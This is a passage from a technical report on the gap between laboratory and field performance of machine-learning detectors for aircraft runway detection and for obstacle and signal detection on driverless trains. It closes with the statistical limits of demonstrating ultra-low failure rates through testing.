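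The near-edge runways also show how well a detector works just outside its training conditions. The first detector was not trained to detect them but still found 57%, while the second found 95%. The second detector would help when a gust pushes an aircraft slightly off the approach path, provided that the rest of the system can use a runway seen from that position.

### Leaving out one image source

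Bougacha and colleagues also tested how well detectors generalise from one image source to another. They trained eleven detectors with the same design on images from five sources: five detectors on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all sources. They then tested every detector on images from each source.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others, probably because it had learned the look of that simulator's runways. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked fairly well on each other's images, since both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Google Earth was the best single source. It combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, which may explain why the detector trained on it did better with both kinds of image.

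Training a detector without one image source and then testing it on that source approximates the step to real images. The aircraft positions stay the same, so a loss of performance comes mainly from differences in how the source renders the scene. The detectors trained on four sources performed nearly as well as the one trained on all five, even on the source excluded from their training.

This result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the detectors would handle images from a real camera. A detector trained without Bing Maps images was still trained on very similar ones from ArcGIS. None of the five sources reproduces a particular aircraft's lens or vibration, or a dirty window in front of the camera, so leaving one source out of training cannot test for these effects.

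All the test images in LARD 2.0 are synthetic, so its scores are laboratory results. Calculating a deviation would also require field results. Zhu and colleagues rate its assessment of the transfer from simulation to reality as only partial. They also warn that a simulated image can look convincing even if errors measured on it do not apply to real approaches.

### Real images by day and at night

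Chigot and colleagues tested their detectors on 200 daytime and 200 nighttime real images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The 1,000 real training images came from 19 other airports and were all taken by day. The synthetic training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 12 and showed 199 airports, half by day and half at night.

One detector learned from real images only and another from synthetic images only. A third learned from a random mixture of both. The fourth used CARE, a domain adaptation method, which tries to make a model treat synthetic and real images alike. CARE adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

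total loss = detection loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

The alignment loss is higher when the network represents synthetic and real runways differently. Training reduces this loss, so the detector tends to learn features that both kinds of image share.

| Training images | Real images, day | Real images, night | Change at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 | −43.4 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 | −14.3 |
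| Real and synthetic, mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 | −23.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with CARE | 67.5 | 43.8 | −23.8 |

In one sense, the last column shows a deviation, because a team that had tested the first detector only by day and then flown it at night would have seen it lose 43.4 points. The obvious cause is the lack of night images in the training data. Synthetic night images recovered much of the loss, although none of the detectors had trained on real ones.

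The adaptation itself contributed very little. CARE scored 0.4 points more at night than the simple mixture. When Chigot and colleagues trained without synthetic night images, CARE scored 1.6 points less than the mixture by day. With only eight test airports, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement must have come from the synthetic images, but it is unclear how much came from the night scenes. Measuring that would require the night score of a detector trained on real images and synthetic daytime images, which Chigot and colleagues do not give.

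The detector trained only on synthetic images changes least at night. It looks the most stable because its daytime performance is about ten points worse than that of the detector trained on the mixture, while at night the two are almost equal. An assessor who compared only deviations would prefer it to the detector trained on the mixture, which performs better in both conditions.

Even with synthetic night images, about 23 points of the loss remain for the mixture. Real runways may be harder to detect at night, or the simulator may render darkness and runway lights incorrectly. Testing the same detectors on synthetic night images would help to separate these explanations. If they scored 65 on synthetic night images and 43 on real ones, the simulator would be the more likely cause. The deviation between synthetic and real images cannot be calculated without such scores.

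Wrong labels could also lower the scores on real images. Chigot and colleagues calculated the labels from GPS positions and acknowledge that poor calibration or clouds in front of the runway can cause errors.

Paul and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of day and night, although only in simulation. The small neural network in their runway alignment system estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Its combined squared error was 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night when it was trained only on afternoon images from X-Plane, and 3.7 and 15.7 when it was trained on all lighting conditions. About four fifths of the increase at night therefore came from missing training data, and the rest remained even with plenty of night images. The network received images of only 8 by 16 pixels, so these proportions may not apply to full-size camera images.

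### Flight tests

EASA and Daedalean began studying landing guidance before there was an agreed method for assuring such a system. According to Cima and colleagues, the first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. It produced a development process with separate steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the version that runs on the aircraft. The second project applied the process to detecting other aircraft.

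According to Georgia Tech's *The June test of the Wayfinder software was first-ever automated taxi, take-off* (2020), Airbus completed its two-year ATTOL project in June 2020 with automatic landings of an A350 at Toulouse. The aircraft used image recognition to taxi, take off and land. The demonstration shows that the technique can work on an airliner, but an assessor would also need to know how often it failed.

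Balduzzi and colleagues published much more detail. In a joint project with the FAA, Daedalean mounted a camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 and flew 18 test approaches in Florida on 31 March 2021. Only some of the runways had appeared in the training data. FAA staff on board watched the system's display.

Before the flights, the developers had measured errors on several sets of stored images. This table gives the median error in the position of the runway's near end:

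| Images used for checking | Median error in pixels |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 0.8 |
| Real images, taken at random from the same recordings as the training images | 1.6 |
| Whole approaches left out of training, three airfields | 1.1, 1.8 and 5.8 |
| Runways left out of training altogether | 17.3 |

The model's errors on real and synthetic images differed by 0.8 pixels, part of which may come from small errors in the hand-made labels. Unfamiliar runways were a far bigger problem for this model than the change from synthetic to real images, with an error more than ten times as large as on familiar runways. On unfamiliar runways, one image in twenty had an error above 312 pixels, compared with 18 pixels on the real images from familiar recordings.

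Some images in the second row date from a fraction of a second before or after a training image. A developer who used only that row as the laboratory result would have expected an error of 1.6 pixels at a new airport.

Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well overall and that they understood the failures. These had very different causes:

| What happened in flight | Cause | Could a test on stored images have revealed it? |
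|---|---|---|
| The system lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp manoeuvres | The computer was too slow and ran the detector only every 1.4 seconds | Only at full speed on the same computer |
| It gave no guidance when several runways were in view | It could not settle on the target runway | Yes, with recordings of parallel runways |
| It calculated the wrong distance and height | The database contained the wrong runway width | No |
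| It followed something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance | The check for unfamiliar images was not yet running | Yes, with suitable images |
| It briefly took a river with two bridges for a runway | The scene resembled a runway's two ends | Only with images from outside airports |
| It did not engage on the last landing | It was too dark, well outside the operating limits | Yes, with dark images |

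These events are hard to turn into a miss rate. The main text mentions two approaches on the first flight in which parallel runways prevented guidance, but the appendix describes only one and numbers the approaches differently. The second flight also continued after sunset, outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), so failures after sunset should not count against its performance within the ODD. Even so, FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure gave it less light than the pilots' eyes received.

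Whether an approach counts as a success also depends on how far from the runway guidance must begin. The system was supposed to provide guidance from about 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. It engaged at 1.9 miles on the first approach of the day, but only at 1.4 miles on the first evening approach to the runway at Sebastian, which left about a third of the intended stretch without guidance. The evening approach counts as a success if the safety assessment requires guidance from 1 mile, but not if it requires guidance from 1.5 miles.

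The published figures are not enough to calculate how far the flight results deviate from the laboratory results. The laboratory errors are in pixels, while the flight comparison used GPS positions with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m. The aircraft also carried a slower computer than the one planned for the product and an unfinished version of the software.

*FalconWing* (2025) compared real and simulated landings more directly, although only with a small indoor drone. The drone landed ten times using a camera-based controller, and powder on its landing gear marked the touchdown points. The study then repeated each landing in a simulator from the same initial state, so that differences in starting position would not add to the deviation. All ten simulated landings succeeded, with an average distance of 0.37 m from the centre line. A controller that knew the drone's exact position achieved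 0.15 m in the simulator, so most of the simulated error came from relying on the camera.

### The Air Sight case

An evaluation under "real-world conditions" may not involve a flight. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assesses Air Sight, a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The evaluation simulated real-world conditions by adding random noise to stored images. On these images, 79% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 75% of the vehicles.

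The paper describes the loss relative to clean images as minimal but gives no results for clean images, so the size of the loss is unknown. Random noise is also a poor substitute for testing in flight, because it may resemble a weak sensor signal but does not reproduce haze, an unfamiliar viewing angle or a vehicle half hidden under trees.

Sridhar and colleagues require a new certification when the distribution of the data changes by more than 30%, and they accept a drift in the model's predictions below the same figure. They do not derive this limit from the harm that a wrong identification could cause. A drift in predictions is also different from a rise in the miss rate, because the total number of predictions may hardly change if a detector starts to miss one kind of vehicle and raises false alarms for another.

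The overall score is 74.7 out of 100, which Sridhar and colleagues call moderate assurance. It is a weighted average of development (78.2), verification (90.0), quality assurance (52.5) and configuration management (61.5). On their scale, a score below 60 means insufficient assurance, so good verification has compensated for insufficient quality assurance, which includes monitoring after certification. This may be acceptable for a system whose failure has only minor effects, but a landing system should have to pass each part separately.

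### What a certification case could use

An applicant for a runway detector could use parts of this work, but none of it amounts to a comparison against a deviation limit.

| Work | Conditions covered | Limit fixed in advance | Unit of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bougacha and colleagues | Good weather at 260 airports, all synthetic | None | Image |
| Chigot and colleagues | Real day and night images from eight airports | None | Image |
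| Balduzzi and colleagues | Two flights on one day, partly after sunset | Operating limits, but no pass mark | Approach, mostly described in words |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Stored images with added noise | 30% drift, without a safety derivation | Image |

LARD 2.0 would be most useful for planning, because it defines a precise ODD and can generate test images throughout it. The results of Chigot and colleagues strongly support a separate limit at night. The Florida flights provide a list of failures that a hazard analysis should cover, including the wrong database entry, which no image score would reveal.

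The flights are too few to establish a miss rate. Even if the system had found the runway on all 18 approaches, a true miss rate of up to about 15% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. An applicant also cannot simply add approaches from other studies, because their ODDs differ. Daedalean's system accepts descent paths of up to 8°, but the limit is 5.2° in LARD 2.0 and 3.8° in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which tests monitors for landing systems.

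Converting scores for single images into results for whole approaches is also risky. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the probability that their system would lose a runway during five minutes of tracking if the detector missed 10% of images. The probability is 1.6% if the system stops tracking after five misses in a row, and 0.000016% if it stops after ten. Like Pai's calculation, these figures assume that misses are independent. At six images a second, a patch of cloud that hides the runway for two seconds causes twelve misses in a row, so the system would lose the runway at either setting.

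In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a major failure when a pilot is flying with a clear view of the runway, and as catastrophic in an autonomous landing. The same detector's deviation could therefore be acceptable for a cockpit display but far too large for automatic landing. The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* also looks beyond the model's accuracy, to safeguards that act during operation and plans for when they are needed. It finds that engineers still need better methods for managing uncertainty in the models.

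A proper comparison would need little new technology. Daedalean's aircraft recorded its camera images, and 18 approaches of about 90 seconds at six images a second produce about 9,700 images. Annotators could label these in about 54 hours at 20 seconds each, and the developers could then calculate the same pixel errors as in the laboratory. LARD 2.0's generator also accepts recorded flight paths, so a team could render each real approach in all five image sources and run the detector on both the real and the synthetic images. The difference between the two results would show how far tests on synthetic images overstate or understate the detector's performance on those approaches.

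## Obstacle and signal detection on trains

Trains brake slowly, so a detector on a train has to recognise people and signals from much farther away than one on a car. In *Results of automatically stabling a train*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a Dutch regional train travels between the moment its camera captures an obstacle and the moment it stops. They allow one second for the electronics and brakes to respond, then assume full braking at 1.1 m/s². The train needs 20 m at 20 km/h, 68 m at 40 km/h and 247 m at 80 km/h. The same formula gives about 580 m at 125 km/h, the speed limit on the line where they tested the train.

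At such distances a person takes up very few pixels in the image. The train's main camera has about 25 pixels per degree of view, so a person 1.8 m tall is about 52 pixels high at 50 m but fewer than five at 580 m. A signal lamp 20 cm across would be about half a pixel wide at 580 m. The train's long-range camera would show the person at that distance about 23 pixels high, but its field of view is only a third as wide, so on a curve the person may be outside the picture.

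Developers also have few examples to train on. Trains rarely meet people on the track, and few trains carry a camera that would record it, so developers stage most of these encounters. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public data sets. It leaves one with 22,302 images of pedestrians out of its comparison because the labels are incomplete in all 135 scenes.

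### Current scores on stored images

RAIL-BENCH gives developers a common test. For its object detection task, Bätz and colleagues selected 2,500 images by hand from research recordings and YouTube videos, covering stations, cities, suburbs and countryside. They split the images by location, so no place appears in both the training and test sets. They keep the labels of the 500 test images secret, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test set. Developers upload their model's outputs and receive a score.

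The best detector in their experiments had first learned from everyday photographs. This table shows its average precision out of 100, with an overlap of 50% counting as correct, before and after further training on the railway images:

| Object | Everyday photographs only | After training on railway images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
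| Light signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

The score for people rose by almost 17 points, although everyday photographs contain plenty of people. Bätz and colleagues suggest that people on railways look different enough from those in everyday photographs to affect detection. The score for signals measures only whether the detector finds a signal facing the train, not whether it reads the colour correctly.

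Size and visibility strongly affect detection. Bätz and colleagues grade each object as easy, moderate or hard by its size in the image and how much of it is hidden. The best detector scored 39.6 on easy objects and 20.8 on hard ones, averaged over all seven kinds of object and ten overlap thresholds. A distant person counts as hard by this measure and is also the object a fast train most needs to detect.

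The detection system also has to identify which track an obstacle is on. Tests of road-lane detection usually allow a fixed error in pixels, but one pixel covers a much greater width far away than nearby. Bätz and colleagues instead set the permitted error as a share of the track's width at each point in the image. When they allowed errors of up to 10% of that width, or about 16 cm, the best model scored 62.5 out of 100 for finding short sections of rail.

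Another of their experiments shows that a good score over the whole image can hide a weakness in its most important part. A model that marks vegetation was trained on an older railway data set in which plants on the track are not labelled as vegetation. Its overlap with the correct area was 84.7% over whole images but only 16.7% between the rails. Training on the RAIL-BENCH images raised the two figures to 90.0% and 60.3%. A team that compared laboratory and field results only over whole images could miss such a failure in both.

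None of these scores can serve as the laboratory result for a particular train, because they measure detection in single images from many cameras and do not give the distance at which a detector first recognises a person.

### The Dutch driverless runs

The fullest account of an obstacle detector on a working line comes from the Netherlands. The passenger operator NS and the manufacturer CAF fitted a regional train with equipment for grade of automation 4 (GoA4), at which a train needs no staff on board. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 automatic runs on the 8 km line between Hengelo and Enschede, sharing the track with ordinary traffic. Every run had a safety driver on board but no passengers. In total, the train covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. All runs took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather, with a few spells of light or moderate rain.

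A neural network detects four kinds of object in the camera images: people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops, which mark the end of a track. Other software tracks each object from image to image, estimates its distance and calculates how far it is from the rails. The train stops if the object is on the track or within 0.5 m of it, and slows down if the object is between 0.5 and 1.5 m away. The developers chose the four classes from what appeared in their recordings, so the network has no class for fallen trees or cows.

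The train carried two sets of sensors, a stereo camera and a box with a laser scanner and three more cameras. Braakman and colleagues measured the distance up to which each set detected objects consistently, with the train standing still in a private yard at Amersfoort:

| Object | Stereo camera | Laser scanner box |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 m | 70 m |
| Another train | 70 m | 90 m |
| Buffer stop | 70 m | 90 m |

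The "person" was a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, because yard workers wear them. These distances are short compared with the 400 m at which drivers in German field experiments typically detected a person in a safety jacket by day. They may also be too long for trespassers, who rarely wear reflective clothing. On the moving train, the team used only the stereo camera because the laser scanner box was not reliable enough, so the relevant distance for a person is 50 m.

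From this distance Braakman and colleagues derive a top speed of 34 km/h, at which the train would stop within 50 m, with no margin. The system should stop the train at least 15 m before an obstacle, which leaves 35 m for reacting and braking and lowers the top speed to about 28 km/h. In stations, where the limit is 40 km/h, a train that first detected a person at 50 m would still hit them at about 22 km/h. Braakman and colleagues note that trains in stations are often braking for a stop anyway, and suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the rest of the route. The actual runs were much faster, with a top speed given as 125 km/h in one place in their report and 80 km/h in another. At either speed, the detector could not have protected a person on the open line.

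In the moving-train tests, the team placed a mannequin on a track in the Enschede yard and let the train approach at up to 20 km/h in dry daylight. The team made at least ten such runs, and Braakman and colleagues report that the system missed no obstacle. It did raise false alarms for people standing safely behind the platform line and for trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. They give no false alarm rate, but station speed restrictions were frequent.

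It is difficult to tell whether the detector performed worse on the moving train, because the stationary test measured detection distance and the moving test recorded only whether the train stopped. The train needs about 20 m to stop from 20 km/h and should leave 15 m clear in front of the mannequin, so it would pass even if it first detected the mannequin at 35 m. The detection distance could therefore have fallen by 30%, from 50 m to 35 m, without changing the outcome of any run. The team could still check for such a drop using the stereo camera images that the train records whenever it moves.

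Counting errors on stored images cannot replace testing under real operating conditions. Braakman and colleagues trained their network on 8,835 images and tested it on another 600, where it mainly missed distant objects, crowds and groups of parked vehicles. Both sets of images came from the same series of tests with the same train, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on an unfamiliar line. Because Braakman and colleagues rate a missed obstacle as most severe if it could damage the train, a hazard analysis that includes track workers would need a separate limit on failures to detect people.

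### Why the safety driver intervened

Most of the interventions that Braakman and colleagues describe were unrelated to detection. The safety driver took over to keep to the timetable when other trains' schedules did not match the data. The driver also moved the train manually when it had lost its position or would not restart after its stop at Enschede Kennispark. If a run ended in the wrong place, the system could not switch to the cab at the other end. The observers on board recorded the number of interventions, but the report gives only "several" rather than a total.

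Early in the trial, the driver also had to intervene as the train approached obstacles, because of problems with the collision avoidance system and its connection to the rest of the train. These events are hard to reconcile with a count of zero misses unless the camera detected the obstacles and the train failed to respond. A person on the track would then have been in as much danger as if the camera had missed them.

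The first week of driverless running required many software updates at once, which made it hard for the team to trace faults to their causes. The team did not have a reasonably stable version until the start of the second and final week. Runs with different software versions cannot simply be combined into one miss rate.

ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023) describes an earlier, similar project in the Netherlands, with a freight locomotive and an obstacle detection system, between 2020 and 2022. CAF also demonstrated driverless running at the De Vork depot and Groningen station, with tests in heavy rain and in snow at night. The Hengelo–Enschede runs lacked these conditions, so detection distances from the CAF tests would be especially useful.

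### Reading signals

On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), trains can receive their speed limits and permission to proceed electronically. No Dutch shunting yard has ETCS, so the test train had to read the signals beside the track with its camera. A Dutch signal can show a colour and a number, and either may flash.

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station*, tested signal reading on the same train and line. The train drove automatically while a driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, watched the video and corrected wrong readings. The system read most signals correctly and made errors mainly in difficult light. On average, it could interpret a signal reliably only 30 to 40 m before the train passed it. At 125 km/h this left the remote driver about one second, and it was generally impossible to notice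 an error, enter the right colour and number, and confirm them in that time.

The camera detected the signals earlier than that. The delay came from deciding whether a signal applied to the train's own track or to a neighbouring one. A score like the one for signals in RAIL-BENCH, which only requires the detector to find the signal, would therefore not have predicted the problem.

Braakman and colleagues suggest cameras with more zoom or a lower speed of 80 to 100 km/h. The lower speed alone would probably not be enough, because at 80 km/h a distance of 35 m still gives the driver only 1.6 seconds. Above about 28 km/h, the system would also read a red signal too late for the train to stop before it. Railways normally warn of a red signal at the previous signal, so a train does not depend on this distance alone, but the system then has to read the earlier signal correctly.

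The remote driver once braked for a red signal because the automatic system had not yet started to. The system usually braked late, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped in time. One of the two remote drivers admitted to being more easily distracted when supervising than when driving. Both were already familiar with the system, so results with other drivers could well be worse.

Neither Dutch report includes the share of signals that the system misread. Braakman and colleagues excluded the reliability of signal detection from their study of remote supervision and referred readers to the report on the driverless runs, which contains no figures for it. The confidence threshold also varied with the model version (70% was among the most common values), so even a complete count of errors would have to be broken down by threshold.

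This gap is surprising because signals are much easier to test than people. Trains pass them often, and the digital map gives their positions. For centrally controlled signals, the trackside system also has data on what each one is showing. If each of the 49 runs had passed ten signals, the team would have had 490 encounters with a known correct answer, without having to stage any of them.

*Computer vision system's operating limitations identification*, from the European research project VALU3S, proposes running a detector for light signals and speed signs on recordings of the same journey in different light and weather, to find the conditions in which the detector fails the safety requirements. Repeating the journey keeps the signals, curves and backgrounds the same, so a change in performance is more likely to come from the light or weather. The description gives no detection results or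 numerical limit. One journey includes only a limited number of signals, and a low sun affects only those in certain directions, so the team would need several routes.

The German project ARTE fitted a diesel train with signal detection for a line without ETCS. According to Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann in *ARTE*, the project aimed to show technical feasibility and to study how staff would work with such a train, which is different from measuring an error rate.

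### AutomatedTrain and the Berlin S-Bahn

The German project AutomatedTrain ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42.6 million from the federal economics ministry. Its trains were meant to run empty between their sidings and the first or last station, at up to 40 km/h. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a rail industry initiative, explains that the project assumed full supervision by ETCS. In this mode, ETCS prevents collisions between trains, so the obstacle detector did not have to.

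Bosch Engineering's *AutomatedTrain* describes how the project tested the detector for a Stuttgart S-Bahn (suburban) train in three stages:

- In August 2024, engineers set up the sensors, computer and software on a stationary model in the laboratory.
- From October 2024, they tested the detector on a moving model at a railway company's test area in Berlin-Spandau. The sensors had the same arrangement as on the later train.
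- In March 2026, they began test runs with the real train on the Stuttgart network, in shadow mode.

Keeping the sensor arrangement the same was sensible because it removes one possible cause of a difference between the last two stages. The Stuttgart runs also show a practical advantage of shadow mode. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), the train is not authorised to run without a driver, but the conversion did not affect its ordinary authorisation for runs with a driver.

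Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* describes a second train, built by Siemens Mobility, which drove itself with only a safety driver on board and could sound the horn or brake when it detected an obstacle. It ran in the protected environment of the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, whereas the first train ran in real surroundings but could not act on what it detected. Their results cannot simply be combined, because the trains have different software, although their hardware is nearly identical. The project could partly solve this by running both sets of software on the same recordings, and Bosch Engineering says that the similar hardware makes it possible to compare the data.

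The partners presented the final results at the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026. Their public accounts describe the equipment, the stages and the successful runs, but give no miss rate, false alarm rate or detection distance for any stage. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that driverless running on open railways is technically feasible. The runs at the test centre support this for a train at 40 km/h in a protected environment, but are weaker evidence for open railways, where the project's other train always had a driver.

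The Berlin S-Bahn trial had the better plan for covering a real mix of conditions. Siemens Mobility's *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* announced that up to ten trains would carry laser scanners and an infrared camera in shadow mode for a year of ordinary service. The company wanted to measure how rain, fog, snow and dirt affect the sensors and to reduce false alarms, then use the system as an emergency braking assistant. The announcement contains no results.

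Even this trial would produce few encounters with people, about 100 in the year for ten trains at the rate assumed for the invented camera. If a detector missed two of them, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate would be about 6%, above the 5.0% limit in that example's hazard analysis. The trial would measure false alarms much better, because they can occur at any time.

### The safe.trAIn safety case

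The safe.trAIn project, which included an example safety case for a driverless regional train, ran from January 2022 to March 2025. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a simulated test field. In a project presentation, safe.trAIn (2025), one stated goal is to evaluate all the project's approaches quantitatively in this test field.

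Simulation is attractive because a driverless train has to work in many conditions. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Fully automated, driverless driving* (2024) mentions construction sites, darkness, fog, rain and snow, and recommends laboratory simulation to avoid expensive field tests. *safe.trAIn*, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, reports that the project's partners supplemented simulated data with a public set of railway images and real recordings from a Berlin company's test area, which AutomatedTrain later used.

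The testing organisation TÜV NORD assessed the example safety case as an independent assessor would, and concluded in *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* that the system did not yet meet its functional requirements, above all the required detection range of 600 m. That range is close to the 580 m the Dutch train would need to stop from 125 km/h, and twelve times the distance at which its stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin. TÜV NORD found the general approach suitable in principle, but wanted the partners to demonstrate more thoroughly that the safety measures are as effective as claimed.

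TÜV NORD also found that the project had not examined the software tools used for training. These tools matter more than in conventional development because an error in one of them can carry over into the detector, where it is harder to find.

Zeller and Schnitzer describe the safety argument from the project's side. It lists 22 possible weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels or a poorly specified ODD, and requires evidence that the developers have dealt with each one that matters for the train. For many of them the project found suitable methods. It could not show that it had dealt with four:

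- the gap between synthetic and real data;
- unreliable performance in rare and unusual situations;
- uncertainty in the model's outputs;
- changes in the data after the train enters service.

The gap between synthetic and real data matters most for the virtual test field, because good results there may not carry over to the railway line. The project had a theoretical argument for handling the gap, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently shows there is no such gap. Their argument instead relies on test tracks or shadow mode to reveal problems with operational data. An applicant following this approach would still need field results before approval.

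### Demonstrations and safety evidence

The table compares the projects. "None given" means that the accounts discussed here contain no such figure.

| Work | Conditions covered | Stage reached | Metric | Laboratory figure | Field figure | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch trial, obstacles | Daylight, mostly dry; mannequin tests at up to 20 km/h | Supervised operation | Detection distance when stationary, misses when moving | 50 m for a mannequin, measured from a stationary train | No misses in at least ten mannequin runs | Stop at least 15 m before the obstacle; no limit on the miss rate |
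| Dutch trial, signals | Daylight, good weather, up to 125 km/h | Supervised operation | Distance at which the reading is reliable | None given | 30–40 m on average | None given |
| AutomatedTrain | Test centre at up to 40 km/h; Stuttgart network with a driver | Supervised operation at the test centre, shadow mode in Stuttgart | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| safe.trAIn | Driverless regional train as a concept | Simulation | Detection distance | Below the requirement; no figure given | None given | 600 m |
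| VALU3S | Same journey in different light and weather | Stored data | Signal detection results, not specified further | None given | None given | Safety requirements, without a figure |
| Berlin S-Bahn | A year of ordinary service, as planned | Shadow mode | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| RAIL-BENCH | Varied places and weather | Stored data | Average precision at 50% overlap | 71.2 for people, 35.1 for signals | None given | None given |

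Only the Dutch obstacle tests have both laboratory and field figures, and these use different metrics, so the deviation between laboratory and field results cannot be calculated for any of the projects. The only numerical requirement for detection itself is safe.trAIn's 600 m, which its system did not meet.

The trials provide good evidence that the parts of a driverless train can work together. The Dutch train followed its timetable, coupled to other trains, stopped before buffer stops and shut itself down. One successful run can show that this is possible, but not that the detector fails rarely enough to meet a safety target.

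The Dutch runs included very few of the encounters that matter most. At a rate of one person per 500 hours, a train would meet about 0.02 people on the track in 9 hours and 45 minutes. Most of the obstacles the train met were buffer stops and trains it was supposed to couple to. These are large and stand in expected places, and the system can even check a buffer stop's position against its map. If the team made exactly ten runs with a mannequin and the detector missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

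Braakman and colleagues state that their train is not a complete or deployable driverless system, and that they tested only the "happy flow", with no deliberately introduced faults. They place its core functions at technology readiness level 6, up from level 4 in the laboratory. An assessor should not treat this level as a safety result, because the scale describes how realistic the environment was in which the technology worked, not how often it failed.

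A detector could probably first meet a safety target during slow movements in a yard. At 20 km/h, a detection distance of 35 m is enough, and a field test would include more encounters per hour than on the open line because staff are on or near the tracks. More encounters also mean more chances to injure someone, so the tolerable miss rate could be lower in a yard than on the line, despite the lower speed.

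## Failures too rare for field tests to measure

Some target failure rates are so low that a component meeting them would almost never fail during a field test. Assessors then have only a count of trials without a failure, and no field miss rate to compare with the laboratory rate. The count puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is often far above the target.

### What a test without failures shows

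Suppose a component fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If all 49 of the Dutch driverless runs had succeeded, the true failure rate per run could still have been as high as about 3/49, or 6%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

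A component that just meets its target will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate equals the target, it has a 5% chance of completing the required number of trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%.

The same rule applies to hours of operation if dangerous situations arise as often as they normally would. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours. The table applies this to a fleet of 20 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

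| Highest tolerable rate of dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 300 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 3,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

### Why more testing does not solve the problem

Civil aviation has long required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

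That same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* made the classic argument that testing cannot confirm such a rate. In their example, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

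Correcting faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to each of six experimental programs. One trend reached the target failure rate after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for at least another *t* hours without failing. The observer can therefore give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours only after it has run for a billion hours without failing.

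Nearly 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the argument still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these leave doubt about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the system's outputs are judged correctly. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the dependability a team can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

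Simulation might greatly shorten the test of the train camera. A target of one collision in a billion hours means a tolerable miss rate of 0.0005%, so the team would need 600,000 encounters without a miss. That would take 300 million hours in ordinary service, but about 104 days in a simulator that needs 15 seconds per encounter. However, the simulated people would have to be realistic enough that the camera would miss fewer than one real person in 200,000 for reasons absent from the simulator. The safe.trAIn project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, even at much less demanding levels.

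In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) apply the argument to AI on railways. They treat a trained model as a black box, freeze it, test it on representative data and use the 3/*n* rule. They consider this feasible where a railway can collect data automatically, but only for low safety levels such as SIL 1. Drawing more random samples from the same data adds little because it brings in no new cases.

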